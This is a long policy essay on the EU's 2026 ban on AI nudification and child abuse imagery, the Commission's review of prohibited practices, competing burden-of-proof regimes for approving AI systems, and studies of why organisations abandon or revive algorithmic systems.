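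The Commission had already proposed a bill to amend the Act in November 2025. The bill, which became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was mainly meant to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. It did not include a ban on nudification when it was proposed, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added one when it adopted its position on 13 March 2026. The European Parliament adopted its position, with its own version of the ban, about two weeks later, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update* (2026).

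The Council's version of the bans focused on nudification apps and child sexual abuse material, while Parliament's focused on intimate images made without consent. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) put the bans on the agenda for talks in Strasbourg on 28 April. Negotiators had reached a provisional deal by 8 May, when the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported it. The governments' representatives confirmed the text on 13 May (Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026)).

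Parliament approved the bill on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Going from a first draft to a law in under four months is very fast for the EU. It was possible partly because the ban could be added to an existing bill, and partly because hardly anyone defends nudification apps.

### What the new bans cover

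The ban on intimate material covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) excludes cartoons, medical uses and virtual clothes fitting in which no intimate parts are exposed. It also allows someone to brighten an existing nude picture, but not to alter it to reveal more.

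The definition excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people whose intimate parts are covered, so Article 5 would not prohibit a fake picture of a woman in a bikini. Many of the Grok pictures were of this kind. Lawmakers had reasons to limit the definition to pictures that show intimate parts, since a broader rule could cover swimwear advertisements and much satire. But a person may find a fake bikini picture nearly as humiliating as one that shows intimate parts, and will have to rely on privacy or criminal law.

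The ban on child sexual abuse material has no consent exception, but it allows activities that national law permits, such as police investigations and tests of whether a system complies. Testers need this exemption because they have to prompt a model for illegal pictures to find out whether it will produce them.

Both bans apply in three situations, which lawyers would call triggers:

1. A provider sells or releases a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
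2. A provider sells or releases a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make it, without reasonable and adequate safeguards.
3. A deployer uses any system for the purpose of making it.

If the Act had only the first trigger, it wouldn't have covered Grok, and a company could avoid the ban by describing its nudification app as a photo editor. Under the second trigger, the provider's stated purpose doesn't matter. An image tool that can edit photographs of real people can usually also undress them, because both tasks require generating convincing bodies, skin and clothing. If users can get such pictures without "significant technical modification", the provider needs safeguards to prevent this.

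The European Parliament and Council of the EU listed possible safeguards, such as removing harmful pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, and acting on reports of misuse. Providers may still develop the underlying ability to generate images of people. This seems the right approach for a technology with many harmless uses, since the people who benefit from an image editor lose very little when it refuses to undress strangers in photos. Providers could still be too cautious and block lawful art or medical pictures.

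It isn't clear how effective the safeguards must be. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but the lawmakers' explanation also accepts measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood and match the state of the art. Suppose a tool edits ten million pictures a day, and one request in a thousand asks it to undress someone. Safeguards that stop 99 per cent of those requests would still let through 100 pictures a day, and regulators might disagree about whether that is reliable.

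A company that has published an open-source model can't alter the copies people have downloaded, whereas one that runs its model on its own website can watch for abuse and fix the filters. The Act covers open-source systems that fall under Article 5, but the lawmakers said corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system. An open-source provider will therefore depend much more on safeguards built into the model before release. The provider is probably not responsible if someone removes those safeguards through serious technical work.

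The third trigger applies even if the provider did everything right, for instance when somebody gets around a tool's strong safeguards, but it doesn't apply to accidents. It may also exclude many ordinary users, because the Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The European Commission says criminal activity never counts as purely personal, so a man who uses AI at home to turn a colleague's photo into a nude probably breaks Article 5 only if his country's law makes that a crime.

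AlgorithmWatch's Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted tools to request consent whenever they depict real people. But under the final law, only systems intended to make intimate pictures are expected to have a reliable way to collect and prove consent, so an ordinary image editor doesn't have to ask for it.

### How the Commission reviews the list

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibitions needs changing. The first result, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026. The Commission had to work out its own criteria, because the Act states how to choose new high-risk uses but not how to choose new prohibitions. It inferred two conditions from the purpose of the Act, and a practice has to meet both:

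- It undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and the current list does not cover it.
- Other EU laws leave a gap that a new prohibition would fill.

The Commission can add high-risk uses on its own within the Act's existing areas, but only Parliament and the Council can change the prohibitions in Article 5. That makes sense because prohibitions have graver consequences, but it also means political pressure can matter more than the review.

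To find candidates for prohibition, the Commission consulted member states and the public and examined news of AI incidents. Most of the governments saw no need for change, mainly because the prohibitions were so new. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 public responses proposed additions. The incident news came from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which contained 3,791 reports from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half concerned matters outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU law. Roughly 760 reports, about a fifth of the total, seemed relevant to Article 5.

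The Commission identified one potential gap, AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. It decided only to monitor several other practices, including addictive design, AI scams, companion chatbots and emotion recognition in migration. It also considered suggestions to prohibit AI in managing migration, cloned voices in consumer products and AI-generated personas in political messages, and found that these uses did not meet the threshold.

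The review supports the new bans but can't have caused them. It appeared about two weeks after the negotiators reached their deal, and its incident data ended months before the Grok pictures spread. Its method is also biased towards harms that journalists can see, because the database collects mostly media reports. A victim of a fake nude picture can show it to a reporter, but a migrant may never learn that software judged them nervous.

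The Commission said it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people when emotion recognition is used in migration, but no such evidence could exist because the rules had not yet started to apply. On this reasoning, such uses will stay legal until some time after December 2027, when authorities begin to learn whether the rules work. People who think the technology is invalid can fairly ask why it should be tested on migrants.

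### Too narrow or too vague?

The respondents who wanted more prohibitions think the list is too narrow. Their best examples are uses that remain legal because of whom they target, such as emotion recognition at borders. The exceptions for crime prediction also support their view, since they leave the most common tools legal. Others think the EU should prohibit only what nobody could make acceptable and regulate the rest. They would treat a border system as high-risk, but their argument will be stronger once the conditions for high-risk systems apply.

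Other critics think the list is too vague. *AI Act in practice*, from the German technology news site heise online, criticizes its "large number of undefined legal terms". The European Commission concedes that the Act doesn't define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or vulnerabilities. "Significant harm" is a matter of degree. A company can read more than 100 pages of guidelines and still not know whether its chatbot is legal, because the Commission says every case needs its own assessment.

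The European Commission's statements about child sexual abuse material show how serious the vagueness is. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission used AI systems that generate such material as an example of serious harm under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. In its 2026 report, it concluded that the ban didn't cover these systems because they don't manipulate children into harmful behaviour. If the Commission found the rule this hard to apply to one of the worst uses of AI, a small company can hardly be expected to apply it more reliably.

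There tends to be a tradeoff between making a ban clear and making it cover new practices. New York's list of chatbot features is more specific than the EU's ban on manipulation, so it tells companies more clearly what to avoid, but it doesn't cover a new trick until somebody adds it. The ban on intimate images combines a precise definition of the material with a vague standard for safeguards. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the best safeguards will change over time, unlike the definition of a naked body.

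### What have authorities enforced?

Sources disagree about when enforcement began. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, says penalties applied from 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Both dates have a basis in the Act, whose chapter on penalties took effect a year before the rules that let authorities investigate. During that year, a company could in theory be fined, but the authorities did not yet have the Act's main powers to build a case.

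Official pages don't show the Article 5 fines that several websites report, so those reports are too weakly supported to rely on. In its August announcement, the Commission said that enforcement of the original prohibitions had begun but mentioned no case or penalty. The investigations into Grok aren't examples of Article 5 enforcement either, because they began before the new bans existed.

A provider or deployer that breaks a prohibition can face a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros can face a fine of up to 700 million. EU institutions can face fines of up to 1.5 million euros.

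Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, including the police, who are the main target of the bans on live scanning and crime prediction. A country that exempts its police from fines would need some other way to make them comply, or they could ignore the bans as easily as San Francisco's police ignored their city's.

National authorities enforce most of the prohibitions, and anyone can complain to them. Member states were supposed to designate these authorities by August 2025, but in May 2026 the European Commission reported that they were still doing so. The Commission's AI Office enforces the prohibitions against systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and against systems built into very large online platforms. It would therefore be responsible for Grok on both grounds. Since 2 December it has been able to test whether the safeguards of Grok and every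 other large image tool are good enough.

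## Who should have to prove what before a system is allowed?

The European Commission left emotion recognition at borders legal because it had no evidence that the planned safeguards would fail. If border forces had needed to show that the software worked, the same lack of evidence would have kept them from using it. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is insufficient. Evidence about a new system usually is insufficient, so the burden of proof often decides whether the system is allowed.

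### Allowed until someone shows serious harm

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that governments should let people try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should have to justify doing so. He reasons that people learn from trial and error and usually adapt, and that old hazards keep hurting people if nobody is allowed to experiment with replacements. Thierer has since applied this default to AI. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the view as letting experiments proceed unless there is a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws against particular abuses.

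Thierer allows exceptions, such as restrictions on uranium and bazookas. He thinks precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Few of the systems in dispute would cause harm that meets all five conditions. A wrongful arrest is physical and immediate but not catastrophic, and the loss of anonymity in public is an intangible harm, which Thierer generally doesn't want to regulate in advance.

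A bigger problem is that the people who have to prove harm often can't get the evidence. The groups that sued over SyRI, a Dutch fraud-scoring system, never saw the model, and most applicants rejected by a hiring program don't know it scored them.

Montana has put a similar default into law. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), the state may restrict the private use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The state therefore has to justify any restriction, and a guess about future harm probably won't be enough.

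### Forbidden until the provider justifies it

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes that high-risk systems be unlawful by default until the provider obtains a licence. To get one, the provider would have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. This resembles the presumption against predictive optimization but covers many more kinds of system.

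A licence could permit one use of a technology and not another. Researchers found that people who often searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease had distinctive tremors in their mouse movements, too small for a person to notice. Malgieri and Pasquale would let healthcare providers use these tremors to diagnose people early, but would deny a licence to a company that meant to discriminate against people with the disease. They would consider allowing face recognition for finding terrorists, but not for ticketing speeding drivers.

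Licensing could start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than a million people. Malgieri and Pasquale don't want to exempt small firms altogether, since a start-up that scores students can do a lot of damage.

The effect of such a regime would depend heavily on how much proof the agency demanded. No company can prove that its system will never discriminate against anyone, so an agency that required such proof would approve nothing, while one that accepted a signed statement would approve nearly everything. Europe's AI Act is close to the lenient end for most high-risk systems, because providers will largely assess their own compliance.

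### Approved in stages, like a medicine

In the United States, drug companies test a new medicine on a few people, then on larger groups, and need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell it. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes a similar agency for software. The agency would grade algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain. Most would never need its approval, but opaque and dangerous ones would need it before anyone could sell them.

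The agency could also approve a system only for certain uses, such as a self-driving system only for highways. Selling it for other roads would then be an offence, which would help prevent function creep.

One of Tutt's sample standards shows why it helps to approve systems in stages. A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 per cent statistical confidence. Proving this would take about 265 million miles of driving without a fatal accident, or about 12 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. An agency that required all this proof before the first sale would in effect ban the cars. Allowing them on easy roads first would produce the evidence needed to judge whether they should be allowed on other roads.

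Tutt draws on the history of the FDA. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a sweet-tasting poison without testing the mixture for safety, and more than a hundred people died, many of them children. Congress then authorised the FDA to review drugs before sale. In 1960 another company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA delayed approval for a year because the evidence was poor, and in that time doctors found that the drug caused severe birth defects.

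Requiring proof from the developer can also create evidence that nobody would otherwise collect. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, Connor Dunlop writes that approval before sale helps a regulator get information that only the developer has. This seems to be the best argument for making developers prove their case, because they can test their own systems much more cheaply than anyone else.

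AI systems are in some ways harder to approve than drugs. A pill stays the same after approval, but companies update software constantly. A system can also work much better in one place than in another, as Epic's sepsis tool did. An agency would therefore have to keep checking systems after approving them, and a good result in one hospital or police force would not be enough to approve a system for all of them.

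| Default | Who must show what | Emotion recognition at a border |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed unless harmful | Critics must show serious harm | The border force can use it now |
| Forbidden unless justified | The provider must meet set requirements | The border force has to wait for a licence |
| Approval in stages | The provider must show more at each stage | The border force can test it on volunteers first |

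The United States is moving towards an approval system for the most advanced models, although Congress hasn't passed a licensing law. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) says the arrangement is voluntary and officials can't block a release. By October, however, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was calling it a de facto licensing system.

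*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, so the public couldn't tell what a company had to show. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would make approval compulsory. Both the framework and the bill concern models, so neither would decide whether a school or police force may use an approved model for a particular purpose.

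### Comparing expected benefit and harm

A simple rule is to allow a system when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, meaning the size of each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a welfare agency is considering software that looks for fraud. The software has an 80 per cent chance of working, which would save taxpayers 10 million euros. It has a 20 per cent chance of having a serious flaw, in which case it would wrongly accuse 3,000 people, who would lose 10,000 euros each, or 30 million in total. The expected benefit is 8 million euros (0.8 × 10 million) and the expected harm is 6 million (0.2 × 30 million), so the agency should use it.

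More generally, if *p* is the probability of a flaw, *B* the benefit of a working system and *H* the harm of a flawed one, the rule allows the system when *p* is less than *B* / (*B* + *H*). Here the limit is 25 per cent. If experts can say only that *p* is between 10 and 40 per cent, the rule allows the system at the low end of that range but not at the high end, so the result again depends on the burden of proof.

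The table changes one assumption at a time, with amounts in millions of euros.

| Assumption | Expected benefit | Expected harm and costs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 8 | 6 | Allow |
| The harm can't be undone | 8 | 10 | Forbid |
| A trial would reveal any flaw | 8 | 1.6 | Run the trial first |
| Losses to claimants count double | 8 | 12 | Forbid |

The original figure of 30 million is the damage if the agency eventually corrects its mistakes. If some families lose their homes before then, some of the harm is irreversible and the damage might be 50 million, which makes the expected harm 10 million.

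Suppose a trial on a tenth of claims would show the agency for certain whether the software is flawed, and would cost 1 million in staff time and delay. A flawed system would do 3 million of harm before the agency dropped it, so the expected harm is 0.6 million. The trial has an expected net gain of 6.4 million, compared with 2 million for using the software everywhere from the start. If the harm were irreversible, the trial would still be better than a ban, with an expected net gain of 6 million. Real trials are less reliable than this, and a short one can't reveal a harm that takes years to develop, such as loneliness from using a companion chatbot.

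The gains and losses fall on different people. If there are a million taxpayers, each gains 10 euros when the software works, while each wrongly accused person loses 10,000 when it fails. Losing 10,000 euros can ruin someone on benefits, and hardly anyone will notice an extra 10. If a euro lost by a claimant counts as more than about 1.33 euros gained by a taxpayer, the expected harm exceeds the benefit, reversing the verdict.

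The agency could instead promise to compensate everyone it wrongly accuses. Taxpayers would then bear the risk and still gain 2 million on average. This is fair if people can find out that the agency wronged them and if money can repair the damage.

The rule makes people state their assumptions, but the department that wants the software will often estimate the benefits itself. The rule also lets a large enough saving outweigh an infringement of rights, which the proportionality test only partly allows.

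### The precautionary principle

The term "precautionary principle" refers to both a weak and a strong rule. Under the weak version, governments may act against a possible harm before they are certain of it. Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* describes a white paper that defends this kind of precaution against the charge that it is hostile to technology. Britannica also gives the weak version, in which the principle only "legitimizes" preventive measures. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *Permissionless Innovation vs the Precautionary Principle* quotes that definition and still calls the approach fundamentally pessimistic.

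The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids a technology until its developers prove it won't cause any harm. Thierer mostly attacks this version. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he points out that, if applied strictly, it would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were dangerous at first and became safer through trial and error.

This objection to the strong version is convincing. Nobody can prove that a technology is harmless, and a ban can do harm too, so a government that applied the principle consistently couldn't ban anything either. But the objection is much weaker against licensing, which requires a system to meet a standard rather than pose zero risk. Regulators certify new airliners before the planes carry passengers, and flying has become very safe.

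The weak version is easy to accept but gives little guidance, because it sets no threshold for how likely or serious a harm must be before the government acts. The worked example suggests being more cautious when a harm is irreversible or falls on people who gain nothing. Thierer's exceptions include irreversible harm, but not smaller harms that are unfairly distributed.

### Too early to know, too late to change

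In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Society can easily control a technology when it is new, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and organisations depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Tutt worries that algorithms will go from "too soon" to regulate to "too late" almost instantly.

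Italy's data protection authority banned the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and ChatGPT the following month. Malgieri and Pasquale think both bans were justified but distressed users who had come to rely on the products. They argue that requiring approval before release would have spared regulators a choice between two harms.

Reviewing products before launch helps with flaws that tests can find, but probably not with effects that take years to appear. A regulator could have checked Replika's age controls before launch, but would have had no data on how attached people become over several years. For slower effects like this, the government needs to be able to change its decisions easily. Collingridge likewise recommended keeping technologies easy to correct.

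### Prohibitions have victims too

A ban on a useful system will leave some people worse off, and they may never find out. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists uses that an approval requirement could delay, including reading scans, spotting rare diseases and matching patients to clinical trials. It argues that holding back an advanced model could do even more harm than holding back a treatment, because the delay could slow progress across the economy.

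The objection is right that delay does harm, and officials have a reason to underrate that harm. The victims of a dangerous product can appear on television, but nobody can say which patients would have recovered if a regulator had approved a good product sooner.

The harm done by delaying a system varies a lot. Delay does almost no harm for software that claims to recognise criminals by their faces, and much more for therapy chatbots. Requiring approval for whole models is hardest to justify on these grounds, because one delay holds up thousands of harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. Licensing particular uses avoids most of the delay to harmless ones.

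Out of Control also argues that approval favours big companies, which can afford lawyers and long delays that start-ups and university labs can't. Lower fees and a deadline for the agency's decision would help, though careful testing will always be easier for a rich company.

### Will others build it anyway?

Developers often say that refusing to build a harmful system is pointless because someone else will build it. Weizenbaum called this excuse immoral. The argument justifies building the system only if someone else is able and willing to build it, their version would arrive about as soon and do about as much harm, refusing would not influence other developers or lawmakers, and it is acceptable to cause a harm that would have happened anyway.

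The record on whether others go ahead is mixed.

| Technology | Attempt at restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser weapons | A treaty banned them in 1995 | Armies have largely stayed away from them |
| Cloning babies | Many countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep | Nobody is known to have done it |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |
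| Poison gas | An 1899 declaration banned shells designed to spread it | Armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War |
| Identifying strangers by face | Google said in 2011 that it had held back such a tool | Clearview AI was selling one to police before the end of the decade |

These are selected examples, so they can't show how often restraint works, but they disprove the claim that somebody always builds whatever is possible. Restraint seems to work best when many countries adopt the same rule and lose little by following it. It fails more easily when a weapon would give a big advantage, or when one company holds back and the law lets its rivals continue.

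Even Google's refusal may have delayed the technology by several years. Refusing can also be worthwhile when a rival will probably do the same damage anyway. If the chance of that is 90 per cent, refusing still prevents a tenth of the damage on average.

The argument is also much weaker for using a system than for building one. If Amsterdam stops scoring its residents for fraud, it can spare them the harm, because Rotterdam won't start scoring them instead. Thierer warns that innovators can move to countries with looser rules, but moving abroad doesn't give a company the right to sell a banned product back home. The argument is strongest for weapons, where a rival's drones can kill a country's own soldiers, and for software that anyone can download.

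Some developers make the better argument that their version would be safer than a rival's. This reduces harm only if the safer product replaces the dangerous one. If both are used, the careful developer has only added to the harm.

### Between yes and no

A government that lacks evidence about a system can allow limited use while it gathers more. The simplest way is a pilot, but many pilots are designed so that they can't fail. A useful pilot has a comparison group, an end date, and a result, agreed in advance, that would stop the project. The Met's camera trial in Croydon had no comparison area, yet the force is expanding its use of static cameras.

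Companies can also use pilots to get around the rules. By the time the company selling thalidomide applied for approval in the United States, it had already distributed tens of thousands of doses there, because the law let doctors give patients a new drug if they called it an experiment. Limiting the number of people in a pilot would prevent this.

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule to continue. If permission to use police cameras lapses after three years, its supporters have to win a new vote with whatever evidence they have gathered by then. When a ban lapses, as California's ban on face recognition in body cameras did, that burden falls on the ban's supporters. Cautious lawmakers should therefore put expiry dates on permissions rather than on bans.

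In a **regulatory sandbox**, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act requires every EU country to set one up or join one. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith doesn't face fines for breaking the Act, but it still has to pay for damage it causes. The regulator learns how a product works before many people depend on it, but officials who have spent months helping a company may be reluctant to reject its product.

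Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to destroy the face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have let the company keep the models. In 2023 the FTC went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The agency ordered Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and banned it from using face recognition for security for five years.

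The threat of deletion gives companies a reason to check their data before training a model, because they could lose the whole investment. But a company with lawful data can train a similar model again, and nobody can delete copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Deletion works best on a model that has stayed on its owner's servers.

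## Who stops AI projects, and for what reasons?

Regulators can order a company to delete a model, but they seldom do. Most discontinued systems end because their owners give them up. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 24 abandoned systems and found that the organisations that built or used them had dropped most of them by choice. Few of those organisations explained why. Their reasons matter in this debate because an organisation may drop a harmless project to save money and keep one that fails every ethical test.

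### Two samples with opposite answers

Chappidi and Singh looked for abandoned systems in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that anyone can contribute to. It had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that describes each organisation's response for words such as "scrapped", "suspension" and "withdrawal", and found 143 cases. They removed 52 of these, mostly because the case didn't concern an AI system or because nobody had actually stopped the system, which left 91.

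Organisations stopped 77 of the 91 systems (85 per cent) only after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 cases. Bias and privacy were the most common, at 41 cases each. A lack of money or expertise contributed to only four.

The paper's text and its summary table give different counts for the other causes. Objections from users, campaigners and other outsiders contributed to 48 or 45 cases, legal concerns to 38 or 37, technical trouble to 26 or 23, and organisational problems, such as a change of priorities, to 3 or 10. Ethical concerns were far more common than any of these on either count.

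Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems and found nearly the reverse. These practitioners described 12 projects that their organisations had stopped, many before launch. In a case-by-case count, technical problems contributed to at least 11 of the 12, organisational problems to seven or eight, a lack of resources to six, and ethical concerns to three. The paper's own totals for the survey are higher because they include five projects that respondents thought their organisations should have stopped but didn't.

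The way Chappidi and Singh found their cases explains much of the difference. A system enters an incident database when somebody complains about it in public, and people mostly complain about harm. A team that gives up on a chatbot because it can't get good data doesn't make the news. The survey reached people inside organisations, who see those failures. But the respondents volunteered after seeing a call on LinkedIn, Slack or a mailing list, and the survey's 12 projects are too few to generalise from.

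Public records could be very misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose organisations stop 1,000 projects, 900 before launch and 100 after. Ethical concerns contribute to 45 of the endings before launch (5 per cent) and 89 of those after launch (89 per cent). Ethics then plays a part in 134 of the 1,000 endings, or about 13 per cent, but a researcher who studied only the projects stopped after launch would put the figure at 89 per cent.

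The survey suggests that some teams could have stopped sooner. One team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations and gave up while still defining the problem, because it couldn't measure them. Two others also lacked reliable examples to train on, but stopped only after training a model. Most respondents said their organisation had no particular process for deciding whether to build, which fits the complaint that checklists are written as if the project will go ahead.

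Three of the 12 teams found it easier to buy a tool or outsource the work. An organisation that does this has stopped building its own system but may well use someone else's for the same purpose, which would not resolve any objection to that purpose.

An organisation may also prefer to give cost as its reason for stopping a project. Stanford University took down its language model Alpaca after critics said it spread misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. They suggest that people who want to stop a harmful project should talk about costs too, including likely lawsuits. That may well persuade a manager, but the argument no longer works once the system gets cheaper to run.

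### Why governments cancel systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. More than half of the systems were in policing and law. A system could be stopped for more than one reason, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

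| Cause of cancellation | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that it was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Intervention by politicians | 8 |

Officials cited doubts about effectiveness more than twice as often as their own concerns about privacy or fairness. Of the criteria that researchers and courts have proposed, whether a system works seems the most likely to persuade the people who run it to stop it. But agencies may also prefer to say that a system didn't work because admitting that it discriminated invites a lawsuit. Doubts about effectiveness also often arose alongside protests or press coverage, so the counts can't show which of them led to the decision.

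Of the 19 cases classed as "legal action", nine were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, and most of the others were lawsuits.

Agencies cancelled 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoria that came before any known use, though Redden and colleagues warn that police in some of those places may have tried the technology through Clearview AI. Excluding the bans and moratoria, 31 of the remaining 43 cancellations (72 per cent) came after the system was in use, close to the 85 per cent in the incident records.

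Governments can stop a project early. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, during a trial, and their review informed its decision not to continue. By contrast, the Australian government kept its automated debt-recovery scheme, known as robodebt, for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The scheme made benefit claimants prove that they had not been overpaid.

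### How a campaign ends an algorithm

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against particular systems, including the 24 that ended in abandonment. This doesn't mean that 60 per cent of campaigns succeed. They chose the cases for variety and good documentation, and counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it. From the 40 timelines they drew six stages, which can repeat or come in a different order:

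1. **Discovery.** People learn that a system exists, or that it does harm. Pittsburgh had experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard of it.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate what a proposed formula would do to the care of 1,200 patients.
3. **Dissemination.** They publicise what they found. Johnson and colleagues report that Oregon decided to halt a four-year-old pilot for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story.
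4. **Dialogue.** The owner responds, often with a denial. When a user posted harmful advice from Tessa, the chatbot of an American eating disorder charity, an executive accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.
5. **Decision.** The owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or drops it, or a court or legislature steps in.
6. **Death.** The owner shuts the system down and deals, or fails to deal, with the damage.

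Comparing fast and slow cases is more informative than the stages alone, which would fit almost any successful campaign. Consumer products were stopped sooner than systems that governments use on people. A chatbot's users know it exists and can post its worst replies, whereas a benefit claimant may never learn that a formula cut their care. Systems that stood alone were also easier to drop than those built into an office's routine. After a court ruled against Arkansas's formula for allocating home care, officials had to find a new way to assess people.

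Cases that went through courts or regulators took the longest, often years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement over the state's Medicaid formula. Somewhat perversely, the systems with the most serious consequences are often the hardest to stop.

Stopping a system seldom repairs the harm it caused. Most owners in the study neither reconsidered past decisions nor paid compensation. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but hundreds of others got nothing. Britain's exam boards did much better in 2020, replacing every grade assigned by an algorithm with a teacher's assessment after students protested.

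### How stopped systems come back

A system can return under a new name. In 2020 the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen. A month later the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan about predictive policing with one about "community policing". In 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's technology, and according to Johnson and colleagues it still maintained versions of the prediction software.

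A stopped project can also continue in another place. Palo Alto dropped PredPol too, but public records later showed that the company had contracts with dozens of other American cities. Chappidi and Singh cite Uber, which suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued in Pittsburgh.

If a supplier withdraws from an AI project, another can take over the work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse American military drone footage. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir.

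Some of these returns are welcome, such as Epic's rebuilt sepsis tool, which predicts much better than the version that researchers criticised. A new version should fix what people objected to in the old one. When the hiring company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software, it dealt with the complaint that faces reveal nothing about ability, but it left open whether an algorithm can predict who will do a job well.

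Cancelling a contract removes only one product, so a city that objects to predictive policing itself needs a rule against using it, whoever sells the software. Chappidi and Singh also recommend that organisations write down the conditions for reviving an abandoned project. Publishing those conditions would help even more, because outsiders could then check whether anything about a revived project had changed besides its name.

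### What can affected people refuse?

The people a system affects can seldom stop it themselves, so most campaigns try to persuade somebody who can. In Brooklyn, tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers opposed their landlord's plan to control entry with facial recognition. They worked with a legal group and protested outside, and in 2019 the landlord gave up the plan. The tenants had advantages that most people lack: they knew about the system before it arrived, lived in one place, and knew where to find the owner.

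Some people resist AI systems without permission. When Amazon put AI cameras in its delivery vans, some drivers covered them with stickers. This stops a camera for a while, but the driver risks their job, and the company can ban the stickers.

Giving communities a formal veto would help the tenants, but someone would have to decide who counts as the community. In one survey cited by Johnson and colleagues, 60 per cent of Indians supported using facial recognition to identify protesters, so a majority vote would have approved the system and left the protesters no safer. Local consent is a good reason to accept cameras when the people who vote are the people being watched, as in a block of flats, but not when the cameras are meant to watch a minority.

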